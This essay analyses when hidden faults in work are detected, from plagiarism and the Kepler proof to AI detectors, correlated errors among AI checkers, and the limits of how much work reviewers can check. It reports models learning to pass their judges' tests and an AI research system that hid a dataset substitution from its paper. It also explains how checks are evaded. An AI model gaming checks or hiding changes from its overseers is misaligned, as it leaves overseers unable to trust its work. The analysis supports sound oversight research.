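Once a model is more reliable than the answer key, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose experts write the answer key for a set of hard calculations and get 90% of the answers right, while the model gets 98% right. If their mistakes are independent, then in 1,000 problems there would be 98 where only the model is right and 18 where only the experts are. The model would be right in more than four out of five disagreements. A grader who always sided with the answer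 key would grade most disagreements incorrectly, and training on those grades would teach the model to repeat the experts' mistakes.

The experts could still find out who was right by rechecking each calculation on which they and the model disagreed. But this method misses mistakes that the model and the expert share, and it doesn't help overseers who can't do the calculations themselves.

### A proof that referees couldn't fully check

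In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Much of the proof consisted of computer calculations. The referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, and the project finished in 2014.

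A proof checker confirmed every step of that version, so people can accept the proof without reading it. The check doesn't depend on how plausible the argument looks or who wrote it. People wrote this proof, but the same check would work on an AI model's proof that no mathematician could follow.

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. If someone defined an arrangement of spheres so that nothing fitted the definition, the theorem would be easy to prove, and the checker would accept the proof. People also have to make sure that nobody has added a convenient assumption and that the checker works. But the definitions and the statement are far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician who could never have written the proof can read them.

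Physics calculations are much harder to check in this way. A physicist has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore and whether an equation describes the real system, and a proof checker can't confirm either judgment. It could still confirm that the algebra follows from the assumptions, which would leave the experts less to argue about.

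## Which conditions made detection work, and do they hold for overseeing AI?

A program could settle whether Hales's proof was valid. Most of the work people give to AI models can't be checked that way, so overseers have to rely on whatever else has helped people detect hidden faults. The table compares the earlier cases on eight conditions that seem to have mattered. "Yes" means the condition was present in the main successes, "partly" means it was present in some of them, and "no" means detection succeeded without it.

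| | Something to compare against | Reason to suspect | Feedback on past judgements | Familiar checker | Many samples | Unadapted producer | Records of the process | Proof a third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bought essays | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Medical ghostwriting | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
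| Disputed authorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI-written text | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Errors in papers | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

A familiar checker, like the editors who used ChatGPT every day, knows how this kind of producer usually works. An unadapted producer hasn't changed the work to get past the detector. The successes in the last row are mostly arithmetic checks and Carlisle's analysis of trial data, since reviewers missed about 70% of planted errors.

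Some of these entries are judgement calls, and we can't tell from six cases that differ in so many ways which condition caused a success. The evidence is also much stronger for some conditions than for others. The only condition that holds in every row is that the producer had not adapted to detection, and experiments support it too. Two commercial detectors flagged less than 4% of AI text that someone had reworked to avoid them. Having a source to compare against is just as clearly valuable, because people who knew no constitutional law could confirm that Guttenberg had copied.

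The evidence that having a reason to suspect helps detection is weaker than it looks. Markers who weren't looking for bought essays caught none and those who were caught 58%, but the two groups were different people reading different essays. The evidence that feedback helps comes mainly from one three-hour workshop with no comparison group. In the BMJ's controlled trial, training helped reviewers catch about one more error in nine, but the gain had shrunk six months later. The evidence that familiarity helps human readers comes from a handful of experts, though tests of programs also support it.

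### Conditions that overseers often lack

An overseer can check a model's output against a known answer or a test when the task has one. Tasks in coding and formal mathematics often do, but tasks like developing a new scientific theory or a company's strategy usually don't. A model more capable than its overseer would be especially useful for the latter.

An easy check only helps if someone does it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a filing cited court cases that didn't exist. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, but neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial court noticed that the cases were invented. The trial court relied on them in an order that was later overturned on appeal.

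The lawyer and the judge presumably had no particular reason to doubt those citations. Overseers of good models will often be in the same position, because checking a reliable model rarely turns anything up. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, that finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, and that the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). A missed error costs c minutes later on, and fixing one now takes R minutes. The checking time that minimises the total is then

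V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10, then q† is 0.85%. A sensible checker spends about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes when 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better model therefore saves the checker time without making the finished work more accurate, until the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time.

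This assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the checker is wrong about it by having an AI model review short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The test used only one model, and its instructions spelled out the costs, so people might react less sharply. But it changed only the expected error rate and kept the checker and the kind of work the same, a comparison that the studies of bought essays lack.

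Familiarity is also hard to keep up. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4% of its rewrites.

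Those two models also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Familiarity with earlier models therefore seems to help through most releases, then suddenly stop helping when a model's habits change. The commercial detector Pangram (version 3.3.2) had the same problem. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, though it flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

Restoring familiarity can take little new data. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors that caught 39.5% of mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra, a model they had never seen. Retraining with 1,150 passages from that model and Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, raised this to 78.9%.

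These studies only cover recognising AI text, but a reviewer's skill at spotting a model's errors seems likely to go out of date in the same way. A programmer who has learned that a model invents function names will catch fewer bugs if the next model stops doing that and misreads the instructions instead.

In every row of the table, the people being checked had few chances to learn what gets past the check. This is the condition most in doubt for AI. A ghostwriter learns what gets past lecturers from a few clients' results, while a model in training gets a score for each of a huge number of attempts. Wen and colleagues' models learned from such scores to write programs that passed their judges' tests. Developers have one advantage over universities, which can't stop students from running essays through a detector. They decide what a model trains on, so they can keep some checks out of training.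 But it is hard to keep those checks completely separate. If developers discard every model that fails a held-back check and try again until one passes, they are also selecting for models that get past it.

### What overseers can do that universities couldn't

Universities seldom see how a student produced an essay, but a developer can record everything a model does. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether such records help, using two open-source systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. In one run, a system made up its own dataset in place of the one it had been given. It recorded in its log that this would allow faster training, but left the substitution out of its paper.

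Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of methodological flaw, such as running several experiments and reporting whichever did best on the test data. Its accuracy was 51% with only the finished papers and 74% with the logs and code as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives the same group's later figures as 53.7% and 81.5%, on a set where half the cases were flawed, so guessing would score 50%.

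The logs, like Wyeth's emails, were informative partly because nobody wrote them to satisfy an investigator. Training models to produce logs that auditors like would probably make the logs less reliable, as happened with a model's written reasoning in Google's small training run.

Developers can also plant faults and see whether their checkers find them. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith had to buy essays to give markers reliable feedback, but anyone can put an error into a document. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models caught nearly all of the first set of errors because they were too easy. Litvak made the test harder by also deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best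 system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

Planted faults test an overseer only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely these 100 faults resemble the errors in real papers. But for those kinds, an overseer can directly measure the share it catches and practise until that share rises. The feedback condition therefore holds better for AI oversight than it did for lecturers.

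Overseers of AI can also get many samples. Mosteller and Wallace had only the papers that Madison wrote, whereas a developer can run a model as often as the budget allows. A fault that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 runs. Similarly, a developer would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below Lijo's 0.85%.

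Running a model more times mostly helps with mistakes that vary between runs, because a mistaken belief will produce the same mistake every time. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the extra runs caught no additional errors.

Overseers can also look inside a model, which nobody can do with a student. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, and compared their answers with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when they answered in words, and 9.1% when the researchers used the classifiers. This improvement is useful but leaves most of the errors in place. The method may also work poorly on new kinds of fault, as a similar detector did in Wen and colleagues' study.

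Other differences make a model harder to catch than a person. A ghostwriter who charges £250 for an essay can't spend a month on it, but a model can keep working without getting tired. Police question suspects separately because accomplices who can't confer tend to contradict each other. Separate copies of a model may give the same false account without conferring, because they are the same model. Many successes in catching people therefore depended on human limits that an overseer of AI can't count on.

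### Checkers that miss the same faults

Of their advantages, developers rely most on being able to use other models as checkers. A second model costs little to run and may contain more knowledge of the subject than any available person has. The main objection is that it may miss the same errors as the model it checks, in which case its approval would make developers more confident without giving them more evidence.

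*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of that agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would lead good models to the same "wrong" answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. This is a problem because people rely more on AI checkers as models' mistakes get harder for people to see.

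Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept only 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate instead would reduce it to 2.0%.

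In this example, accuracy matters more than variety, and the measurements support this. With one type of internal classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false.

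Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. The claims "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true, so two models that accept both must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the error can't be detected from the answers alone.

Adding more models to a panel brings limited benefits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

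k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

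The panel as a whole did no better than its best member, but a panel can do better. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined different models and prompts to make 21 judges, which checked labels for online shopping. The judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Using a different type of checker doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that the two kinds made correlated errors.

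Shared blind spots do much less harm when a checker's job is to point out faults than when its silence counts as approval. If a model reports that a paper used the wrong formula, a person can check the formula, whether or not the model missed something else. In Litvak's test, all the systems' comments together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best system alone caught 71. So the systems had fairly different blind spots, and using several was clearly worthwhile.

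But someone who took a clean report from every system as proof that a paper was sound would have missed the other seven errors. All seven were omissions, which are harder to notice than problems in what a paper contains, as was true of Wyeth's articles. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and none of the systems' reports raised the possibility of unreported measures.

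Gorbett and Jana's earlier method, which measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model, has the same weakness. They found that it stopped working when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair of almost equally accurate models, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

Producers can also adapt to AI checkers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to persuade them. A developer who trains one model to satisfy another should expect the same problem Wen and colleagues found with human judges.

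### The cases nobody caught

The record behind all of this is seriously incomplete because it leaves out the people whom nobody suspected, which makes detection look more successful than it was. We know about the Guttenberg, Wyeth and Rowling cases because somebody found them out. The gap may also explain why the producer in every row of the table had not adapted, since those who adapted well were less likely to be caught.

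Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers know how many bought essays or errors they included. Their results are much less impressive than the famous cases of exposed politicians, but the experiments are a better guide to oversight.

Litvak considers estimating the total number of faults, including undetected ones, by dividing the number found by the share that checkers usually catch. If checkers catch 10% of faults of some type and have found seven, there are probably about 70 in total. The method gives no answer for a type of fault that checkers never catch, because it would divide zero by zero.

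Comparing two checkers has the same difficulty, because the comparison can't reveal faults that neither checker can recognise. Suppose one finds 60 faults in a large program, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's faults, so if they work independently, it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 100. Now suppose the program contains 50 more faults of a kind that neither can recognise. The lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 150.

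Similarly, an overseer who finds no sabotage in a model's work may not know whether there is none or the checks can't recognise it. Planting various kinds of sabotage can help test the checks, but only on the kinds that people or other models can think of.

The gap in the record weakens claims about how often detection succeeds. It matters less for the finding that producers get past a detector by adapting to it, because that finding comes largely from experiments in which researchers knew the right answers. The missing cases would probably strengthen the finding.

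### More work than anyone can check

Oversight can also fail when each check works, because there is too much to check. Ma points out that a community can filter its output only while the time needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the time its members have. An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to be sure of it has to check it again.

Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, for a total of 4,800 minutes a day. The table uses Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, with an average of five minutes.

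| Items per day | Minutes per item | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 9% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. If they instead spent 12 minutes on each item they chose and ignored the rest, they would find only 36% of the errors at 1,000 items a day. They could find more by choosing riskier items, if they had some sign of which those were.

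The problem remains even when error rates are low. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor who reads a few summaries might never notice a hallucination, but at that rate about 1,470 of 100,000 summaries would contain one. Auditing a random sample would reveal the error rate with little work, since the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of summaries. But it would leave nearly all the individual errors uncorrected, so it suits work in which a single error does little harm.

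*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around this imbalance. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The paper argues that companies won't wait for verification, because they keep the savings from unchecked work while much of the harm falls on other people. It also predicts that the supply of good checkers will shrink, because AI models are taking over the junior work through which experts learned their trade. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast either cost is changing.

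AI checkers weaken the argument, since they too are cheap and can run in parallel, but they shift much of the work from finding faults to confirming them. Litvak's best system reviewed a paper for 30 cents, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. All the systems together made more than 3,600, including duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were correct. Someone who wanted the 93 planted errors that the systems caught would have had to sort through about 360 comments per paper to find about nine of them, along with any genuine faults the paper already had.

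Running many detectors at once creates a similar burden. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the combination caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models had a false positive rate of about 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Predictions

This table lists six predictions for experiments on AI models, which should hold if the conditions in the first table matter for oversight. It also lists the findings that would count against them.

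| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who receive no warning will miss most subtle faults in a model's work. | Reviewers doing their ordinary job catch more than half of the subtle faults that researchers plant, without raising many false alarms. |
| Reviewers who expect few faults will check less and miss more. | Reviewers who hear that faults are rare catch as many as reviewers who hear that they are common. |
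| Reviewers' skill will need renewing as new generations of models arrive. | Without feedback or practice, reviewers stay equally accurate across several generations, including models with very different habits. |
| A sign of bad work will become less informative once developers train against it. | The sign predicts faults just as well after that training as before. |
| Records of the process will help more than extra time with the finished work. | Reviewers with logs do no better than reviewers who spend the same total time on the output alone. |
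| An extra AI checker will do worse on the faults that other checkers missed than on faults in general. | The new checker catches both at the same rate. |

The first prediction has the most support from studies of human work, including those in which errors were planted in medical papers and markers raised concerns about four of 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4. But the markers were judging who wrote the scripts, and the medical papers were written by people. To test the prediction directly, researchers would hide faults in work that a current model does for a company and have the company's reviewers check it as they usually do.

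The third prediction would be wrong if it said that skill expires with every release, because Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors coped with 18 of 20 new models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) also argues that such skill is robust, citing the success of Russell and colleagues' expert readers with text from the newly released o1-pro. The majority vote of the five experts stayed accurate, but one of them missed most of the o1-pro articles. It would make sense to test reviewers after each release and retrain them only when their accuracy drops.

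The fourth prediction shouldn't apply to a sound check, such as a proof checker. For other signs, the best test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one loses reward for showing the sign. If the sign still predicted faults equally well in both copies, developers could safely use it for training and monitoring at the same time, and one of the main reasons to doubt human oversight of capable models would be weaker.
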